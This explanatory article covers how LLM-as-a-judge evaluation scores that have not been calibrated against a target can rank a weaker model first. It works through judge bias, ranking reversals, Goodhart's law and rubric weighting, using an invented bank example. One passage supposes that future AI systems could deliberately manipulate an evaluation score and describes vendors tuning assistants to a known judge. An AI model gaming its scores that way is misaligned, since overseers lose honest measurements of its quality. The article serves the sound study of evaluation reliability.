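# How optimising for an uncalibrated evaluation score can rank a weaker AI model first

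## What an evaluation dashboard measures

An evaluation dashboard is a table or chart that ranks AI models by score. Companies use dashboards to choose which version of a product to release, and people use public leaderboards to compare models from different developers. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text. Their answers rarely have one correct wording, so a simple program cannot mark them, and human graders are slow and expensive. Many teams therefore use a second language model to mark the answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge".

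The team wants to measure a target, which is a quality such as whether an expert would accept an answer. The dashboard shows a proxy score, which the software produces in place of the target. If the gap between the target and the proxy score differs from model to model, a weaker model can rank first, and choosing or training models by the score can widen the gap.

### One answer, from prompt to rank

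Suppose a bank is choosing between two customer-support assistants, A and B. (The bank is invented, but the parts of its pipeline resemble published systems.) It takes 1,000 past conversations and has each assistant reply to the customer's last message. In one, the customer writes that a new card has not arrived after twelve days. Assistant A looks up the delivery record, replies that the courier returned the card to the bank, and offers to send another. Assistant B apologises, explains in four tidy paragraphs how card delivery works, and promises the card within three days, although nothing in the record supports this.

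The bank wants answers that an experienced support specialist, with the customer's records open, would send unchanged. Here the specialist would send A's answer and reject B's. But no specialist will read 2,000 answers every time the team changes something, so the pipeline scores them instead.

An evaluation dashboard starts with a rubric, the written and weighted criteria a judge uses for marking. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) describes one for support conversations. The judge decides whether the assistant completed the task and whether it made up an action, then gives five ratings from 1 to 5. Under a fixed rule, a conversation passes if the judge finds that the assistant completed the task (or rightly transferred the customer, or rightly treated the request as out of scope), made up no action, and earned at least 4 for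 following the workflow. The rule does not use the ratings for communication quality and efficiency, so a conversation can pass even if the assistant was curt. Whoever wrote the rule made that choice, which may or may not suit the bank.

The reference label is the answer or verdict that the team treats as correct. The bank uses the reply that a human operator sent at the time, which is the obvious choice but not an entirely safe one. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, used an AI agent to check 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 operator replies in a company's support logs. The agent could verify 74.8% of the claims against the knowledge base and customer records available to the support assistant. Many of the others may have been true, since about half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. In the card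 case, an operator might have seen on an internal screen that a second card was already in the post. The reference reply would then mention the second card, and Assistant A could lose marks for omitting a fact it had no way to find.

The judge, usually a language model, receives the conversation, the rubric and the reference, and returns its marks. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) prints instructions for such a judge to score each dimension independently ("do not let a high score on one dimension inflate another") and to consider only information that the assistant could see. These precautions are sensible, but including them in the instructions doesn't show that the judge follows them. Suppose that in the card case the judge passes both answers. A deserves its pass, but B passes because its answer is fluent and looks complete, and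 the judge overlooks the unsupported promise.

The software repeats this for all 1,000 conversations and counts the passes. A has 780 and B has 810, so the dashboard shows A at 78% and B in first place at 81%. B's undeserved pass on the card question counts as much as A's deserved one. If specialists would have accepted 760 of A's answers and 700 of B's, the dashboard ranks the two models in the wrong order, which is called a ranking reversal.

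In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) track two measures at Nubank, a company with over 100 million users. One is customer satisfaction, surveyed right after a support contact, and the other is the share of requests that the automated service resolves without a human. They warn that the two usually trade off, because a team can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff and keeping the easy cases for the AI. These live measures are probably closer to what Nubank wants than a judge's scores, but they are still proxies. A team has to state its target before anyone can check a score against it.

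### What "uncalibrated" means

Calibration means measuring how the proxy score relates to the target and adjusting the score accordingly. It requires a calibration set, which consists of answers that have both a judge's mark and a trusted human label. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) uses such a set to compare an LLM judge's marks with those of an expert auditor, who labelled 522 support cases on three yes-or-no criteria. The judge did better than ordinary human annotators on almost every metric.

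A score is uncalibrated when nobody has measured this relation. The judge behind it may be excellent and the ranking may be right, but without that measurement nobody can tell from the 81% figure.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe the usual mistake as treating judge scores as if they were on the same scale as the target. They tested five model configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100. The ordinary intervals around raw judge scores contained it in none of 50 repetitions, while intervals that allowed for calibration contained it about 95% of the time. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the experiment is good evidence that a team can align a cheap judge with a stronger one, but weaker evidence about alignment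 with human opinion.

How much calibration a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. Landesberg and Narayan separate claims about levels ("B's answers are acceptable 81% of the time") from claims about rank ("B is better than A"). A judge that added five points to every model's score would make every level wrong but leave the ranking intact. The ranking can change when the judge adds different amounts for different models. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes judge scores disclose whether the scores are raw or corrected, how large the calibration set was, and whether they used one calibration for all the models. It says that using one calibration for all of them needs a justification.

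"Calibration" also has another sense in machine learning. Some judges attach a confidence to each verdict, and researchers call a judge well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other subtly wrong. Most of the models were over-confident. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 49.7% of cases, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points.

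Over-confidence matters to a team that sends only the doubtful cases to human reviewers, but it doesn't directly affect a pass rate, which ignores confidence. Conversely, a judge could report 80% confidence every time, be right 80% of the time, and still make most of its mistakes in B's favour. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also treats confidence as a measurement problem distinct from agreement with humans. An "uncalibrated score" is therefore one that nobody has compared with the target, however confident the judge is.

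### Describing the errors

For pass-or-fail marks, two numbers describe a judge. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose specialists label 200 answers, half of them good, and the judge marks the same 200:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 good answers | 90 | 10 |
| 100 bad answers | 30 | 70 |

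The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. It passes 120 of the 200 answers, so the dashboard shows 60% when only 50% are good. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a judge with the same two values to show that the size and direction of the error depend on the model being tested. If 75% of a model's answers are good, the judge wrongly fails as many answers as it wrongly passes, and the score is correct. The score is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it. They also describe a judge that passes every answer, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 and gives every model a score of 100%.

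Collecting more data also reduces random error but not systematic error. If an assistant's true pass rate is 80%, the rate in a sample of 100 conversations will typically be off by about four percentage points because of which conversations the team happened to draw. With 10,000 conversations, it will typically be off by less than half a point. But if the judge gives B five undeserved passes in every hundred conversations because its answers use bullet points, B's score will be five points too high whether the judge scores 100 conversations or 100,000.

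Adding data can make systematic error harder to notice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied the error that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. This error does not shrink as items are added, so the usual confidence interval narrows around a wrong value and contains the right one less and less often. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the results, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Averaging over several judges reduces the error from their disagreements but cannot remove a fault they share. Messing states that finding out which judge is right requires labels from outside the pipeline.

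The last measure, Kendall's tau, expresses how far two whole rankings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five assistants make ten pairs. If the dashboard and the specialists disagree only about which of the top two is better, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, even though the team has released the wrong assistant. Tau would also be 0.8 if they disagreed only about the bottom two, which would not have affected the release. With only two assistants, as at the bank, tau is either 1 or −1.

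### Goodhart's law

In practice, people optimise for the scores on a dashboard. They keep whichever version scores higher, rewrite prompts until the score rises, and train new models on the judge's scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart first presented *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies it as the first paper to refer to the law. The paper describes Britain's experience after the authorities changed how they managed money and credit in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In its original form, the law is that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities rely on it to control something. Central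 banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved in step with incomes, but the link broke down when they began to use those measures to guide policy.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can occur on the bank's dashboard. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for scoring errors in an assistant's favour, so the winner is probably worse than its score suggests. In the extremal variant, marks and quality were correlated in the answers the team had seen, but an assistant reaches a very high score with different kinds of answers, for which the correlation no longer holds. In the causal variant, the team notices that good answers tend to be long and tells the assistant to write more, which raises the score without improving quality. In the adversarial variant, a vendor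 who knows which judge the bank uses builds an assistant to score well with that judge.

The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, so they can occur when a team simply chooses from a list. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The causal variant requires someone to intervene, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with answer length. The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims, though that party need not be human. The same paper considered its own models too weak to manipulate a score deliberately but thought it plausible that later systems could.

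### Misranking with and without optimisation

A dashboard can rank the wrong model first even when nobody has tuned a model for its score. Lee and colleagues had recent judge models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compare answers by six models from 2023. They found that the judges' raw scores can produce a different ranking from that of human voters. The six models are older than the judges, so no developer could have tuned them to score well with those judges. The error came from the judges' scoring, and a correction based on human labels brought the ranking closer to the voters'.

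A score can also start out informative and become misleading because people optimise for it. Results from Stoianov and colleagues come close to demonstrating this. They trained one version of an assistant with a reward that included points for matching templates of operators' answers, and trained the final version without those points. A judge that compared the two versions' answers against such templates picked the template-trained version in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Experts also found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9% for the final version.

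The researchers had checked their judge against human annotations, but those annotations concerned conformity to a template, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether conversations were closed. The comparison involves only two versions, and a closed conversation is not always a solved problem, as Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge. Optimising for a judge's score does not always lead to this mismatch. Gupta and colleagues also used judge scores to improve their assistants, but they first required a minimum level of agreement among human raters. They report a strong correlation between the judge scores and results with live customers.

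## When a biased judge puts the weaker model first

A judge that fails some good answers and passes some bad ones can distort every model's score, but it changes the order of two models only under certain conditions, which follow from a little algebra.

### The expected pass rate

Separate a model's answers into good and bad. The judge passes a share of the good ones equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the bad ones equal to 1 minus its specificity. On average, then, the dashboard will show

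expected pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues derive this equation from the law of total probability. Rearranging it makes the effect on rankings easier to see:

expected pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

Here J is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. A model with no good answers would score 1 minus the specificity, and each extra point of true quality adds J points to the score.

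Suppose the bank tests newer versions of its two assistants, and specialists would accept 80% of A's answers and 76% of B's. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. Its J is 0.6, so A scores 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 78% and B scores 30 + 0.6 × 76 = 75.6%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, but A is still ahead. Any judge with a positive J and the same error rates for both models would also put A ahead, because the gap between the scores is J times the true gap. A J of 0 would give both assistants the same score, and a negative J would reverse their order. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from random error, so with this judge the bank would need nearly three times as many conversations to tell the assistants apart as it would with specialists' marks.

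Even a poor judge can therefore rank models well. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, simulated such a judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The judge marked models against its own answer key, which had the correct answer to 60% of the questions and a randomly chosen wrong answer to the rest. It preserved the true ranking almost perfectly. A model's correct answer matches this key 60% of the time. A wrong answer matches only when the key is also wrong (40% of the time) and has the same one of the three wrong options, so it matches about 13% of the time. Models that answer 80% and 90% of the questions correctly would score about 51% and 55%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks higher because the errors in the key don't depend on which model is answering.

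### The condition for a reversal

A real judge's bias, meaning a model's expected proxy score minus its true score, can differ from model to model. The weaker model comes out ahead when its bias exceeds the stronger model's bias by more than the true gap between them:

bias of B − bias of A > true rate of A − true rate of B

Suppose the judge likes B's polished layout, whether or not the content is sound. On A's answers it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. On B's it has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Out of 1,000 answers from each assistant, the expected counts are:

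| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 800 | 760 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 720 | 722 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 40 | 72 |
| Score on the dashboard | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Judge bias | −4.0 points | +3.4 points |

The biases differ by 7.4 points and the true gap is only 4, so B leads by 3.4 points.

The judge is reasonably good on both models, with a J of 0.70 on A and 0.65 on B, but it is more lenient towards B. With the error rates it has on A, it would have given B 73.2%, and A would have led by 2.8 points. Its sensitivity is five points higher on B, which adds 38 passes across B's 760 good answers. It is also ten points more likely to pass a bad answer from B, but B has only 240 of those, so this adds 24 passes. Only the difference in sensitivity was large enough to reverse the order by itself. A team that looks only for undeserved passes, such as the one for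 B's invented delivery date, could miss this larger problem, that the judge fails one in ten of A's good answers but only one in twenty of B's.

Since this error is systematic, testing on more conversations only makes the wrong order look more certain. The table below gives a typical 95% confidence interval for B's lead, treating the two assistants' results as independent. (Both assistants answer the same conversations, so the real intervals would usually be somewhat narrower.)

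| Conversations | Typical interval for B's lead | Chance that B ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8.1 to 14.9 points | about 70% |
| 1,000 | −0.2 to 7.0 points | about 96% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 to 4.6 points | over 99.9% |

B actually trails by 4 points. The interval from 100 conversations is wide enough to include a lead of −4. The interval from 10,000 excludes both −4 and zero, so anyone who trusted the judge would conclude that B is better beyond reasonable doubt. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case from a test on biology questions, in which raw scores put the less accurate of two models ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

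### When the judge's answers serve as the key

The bank's judge reads an answer and decides whether to pass it. On a multiple-choice test, a team without an answer key can use a judge more simply, by having it take the test and treating its answers as correct. Proposition 1 of Dorner and colleagues shows that this can rank the models in the exact reverse of their true order. It happens when each question has two possible answers and every model under test gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong.

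Suppose the judge's answers are used as the key for 100 two-option questions, and the judge gets 70 right. One model gets 80 right and another gets 90, and both are right wherever the judge is, so each earns 70 marks on those questions. On the other 30 the key is wrong, so a correct answer earns nothing, while a wrong answer matches the judge's and earns a mark. The model with 80 correct answers is wrong on 20 of these questions and scores 90 in total. The model with 90 correct answers is wrong on 10 and scores 80. A perfect model would score 70, less than either of them.

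The pass-rate equation gives the same result. This judge passes every wrong answer, so its specificity is 0. It also fails some right answers, which makes J negative for every model tested. Its sensitivity falls from 70/80 to 70/90 as the models improve. A judge can thus be right on 70% of the questions and still pass these models' wrong answers at a higher rate than their right ones.

Dorner and colleagues illustrated the proposition on MMLU with GPT-4 as the judge, which was 84% accurate on that test. Their demonstration was semi-synthetic: it used GPT-4's real labels and Claude Sonnet's real answers, but the researchers created two better models by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers until its accuracy had improved by 5% and by 10%. They also ranked GPT-4 itself and the true answer key. GPT-4's answers always match its own labels, so it scores 100%, while the true key scores only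 84%. The example fits the proposition loosely, since MMLU questions have four options and the made-up models are strictly better than Claude but not necessarily better than GPT-4.

Their other demonstration used only real models. Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the labels for the ten models that led the MMLU ranking on HELM, a public leaderboard, in July 2024. The ranking was not fully reversed, but the researchers describe it as "strongly perturbed". Some disturbance was inevitable because Llama-3 70B was itself one of the ten, and its own labels gave it a perfect score. The two demonstrations show that the mechanism works with real labels, but newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results don't show how often current judges misrank current models.

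### Why high agreement does not secure a ranking

Teams often defend a judge by quoting its agreement with humans, the share of answers on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. Like accuracies of 84% and 79%, this figure can sound respectable, but it guarantees little about bias. Proposition 2 shows that if the agreement is r, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction.

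A judge's agreement rate counts its mistakes without regard to their direction. A judge that agrees with specialists on 90 of every 100 answers disagrees on ten. If five of those are undeserved passes and five are undeserved fails, they cancel out and the model's score is correct. If all ten are undeserved passes, the score is ten points too high, and if all ten are undeserved fails, it is ten points too low. Any of these splits is possible if the model has enough bad answers for the judge to pass wrongly and enough good ones for it to fail wrongly.

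A judge's bias can raise one model's score and lower the other's, so agreement of r on both models guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. To guarantee the right order for two models that are 2 points apart, the judge would need agreement above 99% on each. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points, so hardly any judge could meet this standard.

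The bank's judge agrees with specialists on 88% of A's answers and 89% of B's, so if anything it seems slightly more reliable on B, the model it overrates. With the same agreement rates and the worst possible split of mistakes, A could have scored 68% and B 87%.

This is a worst-case bound, and a judge whose mistakes mostly cancel will do much better. A low figure also doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, as the simulated judge with the 60% accurate key shows. To find out whether a judge can rank two models, a team has to count each model's undeserved passes and undeserved fails separately.

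Proposition 3 gives a sufficient condition for a correct ranking. If any two models on the dashboard truly differ by at least ε, and each model's score is biased by less than ε/2 in either direction, the ranking will be correct with enough data. Two biases that are each less than half the gap cannot close it, and random error shrinks as the team adds items. For the bank, ε is 4 points, so the condition requires both biases to be smaller than 2 points in either direction, but they are −4.0 and +3.4.

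The condition is stricter than necessary, since equal biases preserve the order however large they are. But a team rarely has grounds to assume that the biases are equal, and the condition applies to corrected scores as well as raw ones, so it supports using human labels to remove the bias. However, Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can at best halve the number of human labels required.

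### How likely the worst case is

When the judge writes the answer key, the stronger model's extra right answers raise its score relative to the weaker model's where the judge is right and, at least when there are only two options, lower it where the judge is wrong. The weaker model ranks first if more of the stronger model's lead comes from questions the judge gets wrong than from questions it gets right. This is unlikely for two models that are much weaker than the judge, because the judge can probably answer most of the questions that separate them. It is much more likely when both models are better than the judge, and a team testing the newest models may have no stronger judge available.

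Proposition 1 also assumes that better models are strictly better, meaning that they get right everything a weaker model gets right, which is never quite true. Dorner and colleagues took the idea from Mania and Sra's *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020). Mania and Sra compared 66 programs that classify photographs and measured, for every pair, the share of images that the less accurate program got right and the more accurate one got wrong. This share was under 9% for all pairs and under 5% for 76% of them. In a worked example with independent errors, the share would be between 12% and 18% for pairs drawn from three programs with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%.

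So the assumption is a fair approximation for image classifiers, or at least for those of 2020. It is weakest for models of similar accuracy, which are the ones a team most needs help ranking. If two models are 2 percentage points apart and the weaker alone is right on 4% of questions, then the stronger alone is right on only 6%. Neither model is close to being strictly better, and the judge's errors could put either one first.

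The distortion is also smaller on a test with more than two options, because a model and the judge can choose different wrong answers, and the model then rightly earns no mark. How much this helps depends on how often models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models' answers to four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. At that 60% rate, the strictly better models with 80 and 90 correct answers would score 82 and 76. The order is still reversed, but the gap is 6 points instead of 10. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so choosing a judge from another company is only a partial remedy.

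Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge, treating its answers as correct. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, and tended to understate that of stronger ones. Proposition 1 relies on bias in this direction, but the bias reverses a ranking only where it falls faster than accuracy rises. If a model gains ten points of accuracy and its bias falls by six, its score still rises by four.

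The bank's judge has an easier job than a judge that must write the answer key, because it is given the customer's records and a reference reply. Detecting an unsupported promise of a delivery date may be easier than writing a good answer. Proposition 1 does not cover this kind of judge, but the general condition for a reversal does.

Some evidence suggests that judges can assess models stronger than those they were calibrated on. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges' comparisons of pairs of transcripts, taken from tasks the models had solved correctly, to predict how well each model would do on harder tasks. The predictions were calibrated on older models, and their error did not grow as newer models increased their lead over the best older one. But judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models,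 which write out long working before they answer. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the working from the judges only roughly halved the error. A change in the kind of model seems to have caused more error than an increase in capability, which should worry any team whose dashboard compares the two kinds, because a bias against one kind does not cancel out in the comparison.

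Studies that compare whole rankings have had results ranging from reassuring to poor. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested eleven retrieval models, which find documents relevant to a query, on four datasets, giving 220 pairs of models to compare. On a common measure of the quality of the top ten results, the order of 27 pairs differed depending on whether the labels came from a language model or from humans. In 20 of those, the difference was within the noise of the human labels, so the correct order is unknown. Retrieval may be a favourable case, because the models return existing documents and the judge therefore can't favour a model's writing style.

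Which chat model ranks first can depend on which judge is used. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found two judges that agreed with human voters about the better model in 22 of 23 pairs. Other judges failed to recover the voters' preference in at least a quarter of the pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. This fits Dorner and colleagues' argument that the limit is bias rather than noise. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges put three different models first on one benchmark, though four of the five ranked the models identically on another.

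None of these comparisons of whole rankings found a complete reversal, which requires an unusual combination of circumstances. Two models next to each other on a dashboard can swap places much more easily. Suppose the bank's judge passes the same share of both assistants' bad answers, but passes 90% of A's good answers and a higher share of B's. B, which is truly 4 points worse, overtakes A once the judge passes more than about 93.7% of B's good answers. If B were only 1 point worse, 91% would be enough.

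## Writing the rubric: criteria, weights and wording

In the bank's test, B came first because the judge made different mistakes on each assistant's answers. A rubric can also put B first when the judge makes no mistakes. Whoever writes the rubric decides which criteria to include, how to word them, how much each counts, how many levels to mark on, and whether the judge marks the criteria separately or all at once. Any of these choices can favour one model, because models differ in which criteria they tend to meet.

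### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

Suppose the bank replaces its fixed pass rule with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, and the weights add up to 100%. With four equally weighted criteria, the two replies about the missing card would score as follows:

| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The claims agree with the customer's records | yes | no |
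| The customer learns what will happen next | yes | yes |
| The answer apologises for the delay | no | yes |
| The answer has clear paragraphs | no | yes |
| Score with equal weights | 50% | 75% |

Every verdict in the table follows the wording of its criterion. B meets the second criterion with a made-up delivery date because the criterion doesn't require the date to be true. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores a correct "Paris" because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing.

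A would win if accuracy counted for more than twice as much as each of the other criteria. Suppose someone then adds two more criteria, "shows empathy" and "has a friendly tone". B's apology meets both and A's plain reply meets neither, so B now leads by 83% to 33%, and A would win only if accuracy counted for more than four times as much as each of the others. The rubric now rewards B three times for one apology. Manners have this much weight because someone wrote several criteria about them, even though nobody at the bank decided they should matter so much.

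The weight given to one criterion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge's verdicts match the specialists' exactly (80% for A and 76% for B), but the rubric also has a layout criterion, which 60% of A's answers and 95% of B's meet. B then ranks first if layout has more than about 10% of the weight.

The contact-centre rule described earlier avoids this problem by failing any conversation with an invented action, however good the rest is. But the judge's mistakes on that criterion then decide many of the results.

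### Setting the weights

Yang and colleagues found that asking a language model how much each criterion should count barely helps. They used six benchmarks made up of pairs of answers, each pair labelled to show which answer is better, and measured how often the rubric score picked the better one. Weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly changed this accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction, compared with equal weights.

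Their own method asks the model an easier question, which is which of two criteria matters more for this prompt. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The method then fills in a table, A, in which a more important criterion gets a fixed ratio (say 3) over a less important one, and ties get 1. The weights w solve Aw = λw, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. If the comparisons are consistent, the weights reproduce the ratios exactly and λ equals the number of criteria. If λ is much larger, the model compares the criteria again, this time seeing its earlier reasons.

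If accuracy outranks the other three criteria in the bank's first rubric and those three tie, a ratio of 3 gives accuracy half of the weight, and A wins by 67% to 50%. Adding the two extra criteria about manners makes B win again, by 62.5% to 50%, because each overlapping criterion still adds its own weight. A team therefore has to merge overlapping criteria as well as weight the criteria.

The method raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points (the largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2%). The researchers chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may slightly overstate the gains, although every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat equal weights on average. Even with the better weights, the wrong answer scored higher in 18% to 39% of pairs, so weighting is only one of the problems. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of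 criteria (ten criteria need 90 questions per prompt). The model's answers may not reflect what matters in a specialised field, so a bank with support specialists could ask them which criteria matter most.

### Whether the judge follows the rubric

Good weights help little if the judge's verdicts don't depend on the criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria come from clinicians. They took one criterion for each conversation, had a language model reverse its meaning, and asked the judge to mark the same answer against both versions. The verdict should flip, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs when the model Gemma-7B wrote the answers and 32.2% when Llama-3.1-8B did.

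In most of the other pairs, the judge found that the answer violated both the criterion and its reverse. Some of those verdicts may be right. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a reversed criterion is not always the strict logical opposite of the original. For example, an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor meets neither "recommends seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor".

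They also kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer, using 493 pairs in which a model had tried to write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge was right about both answers in 37.7% of pairs and wrong about both in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25% for each of these results.

These alarming figures describe one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often various judges reach the right verdict on a single criterion, where guessing scores 50%. The same model scored about 65% on the easier part of the test, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. On the harder part, GPT-4o fell to 56%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% and o3 scored 85%. The o3 score is probably too high, because o3 was one of the two models that settled the labels for the hard cases. Still, judges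 differ so widely that we can infer little about a stronger judge from these flip rates. The bank would have to run the reversal test on its own judge.

Some judges give an overall verdict as well as a mark for each criterion. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, define "schematic adherence" as the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the criterion marks can explain. They fit an equation of the form

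overall verdict = constant + b₁ × mark₁ + … + b₅ × mark₅ + error

and a more flexible version with squares and products of the marks, and take the better fit. If the verdicts follow from the marks, the error is small. They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, with criteria for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The share left unexplained was:

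| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

All of these judges are now old. The figures may also overstate the problem, because the instructions told the judge to consider how much each criterion should weigh in each question's domain. A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for different questions, so a single equation would fit its verdicts badly.

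A team can avoid the issue by calculating the total from the criterion marks, as the bank's checklist does. But Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between the marks for most of the criteria. Correlations this high suggest that the judge based all five marks on one general impression, although good models may well be good at several things at once. If B's layout makes a good impression, B may also gain marks for correctness, and no choice of weights would remove them.

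The published ranking showed none of this. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into chess-style ratings, and after that conversion the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

### The order of the options

A judge that scores on a scale from 1 to 5 is usually given a description of each level and picks one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rearranged the five descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

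The researchers then ranked four answers to each prompt by their marks with the levels in the normal order, and again by their average marks over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B had no overall lean towards one position, but its marks for individual answers still moved enough to change its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

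This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers. A dashboard is less exposed because it averages over many prompts, but averaging would not remove a shift that consistently helps one model. The study did not measure that kind of shift.

The order of the criteria can also affect the marks. When a judge marked several criteria in one call, moving one up or down the list changed its average mark by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

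Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging over different random orders worked better, at least for judges with a strong position preference. Five orders gave about 85% of the improvement in agreement with human marks that ten did, whereas marking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. For five of the six judges, the position preference was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine.

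### One criterion at a time, or all together

Marking a whole rubric in one call is cheaper, but the verdict on one criterion can then depend on which others are marked with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. In one of its examples, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it marked them separately. When it marked them together with a third criterion, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2.

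On HealthBench, 88.7% of the verdicts from Qwen3-32B were the same in both modes, but the complete set of verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. An answer had up to ten criteria, and a single changed verdict was enough to break the match. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so about 30% of the time. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the changes, since every model tested was at least 98% consistent when it repeated the same task.

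Marking one criterion at a time may not always be best. Pan and colleagues found that it made judges more accurate, but the interference study also compared the verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, with mixed results. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it marked criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), while the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it marked them together (77.3% against 72.9%). Related criteria may sometimes provide useful context.

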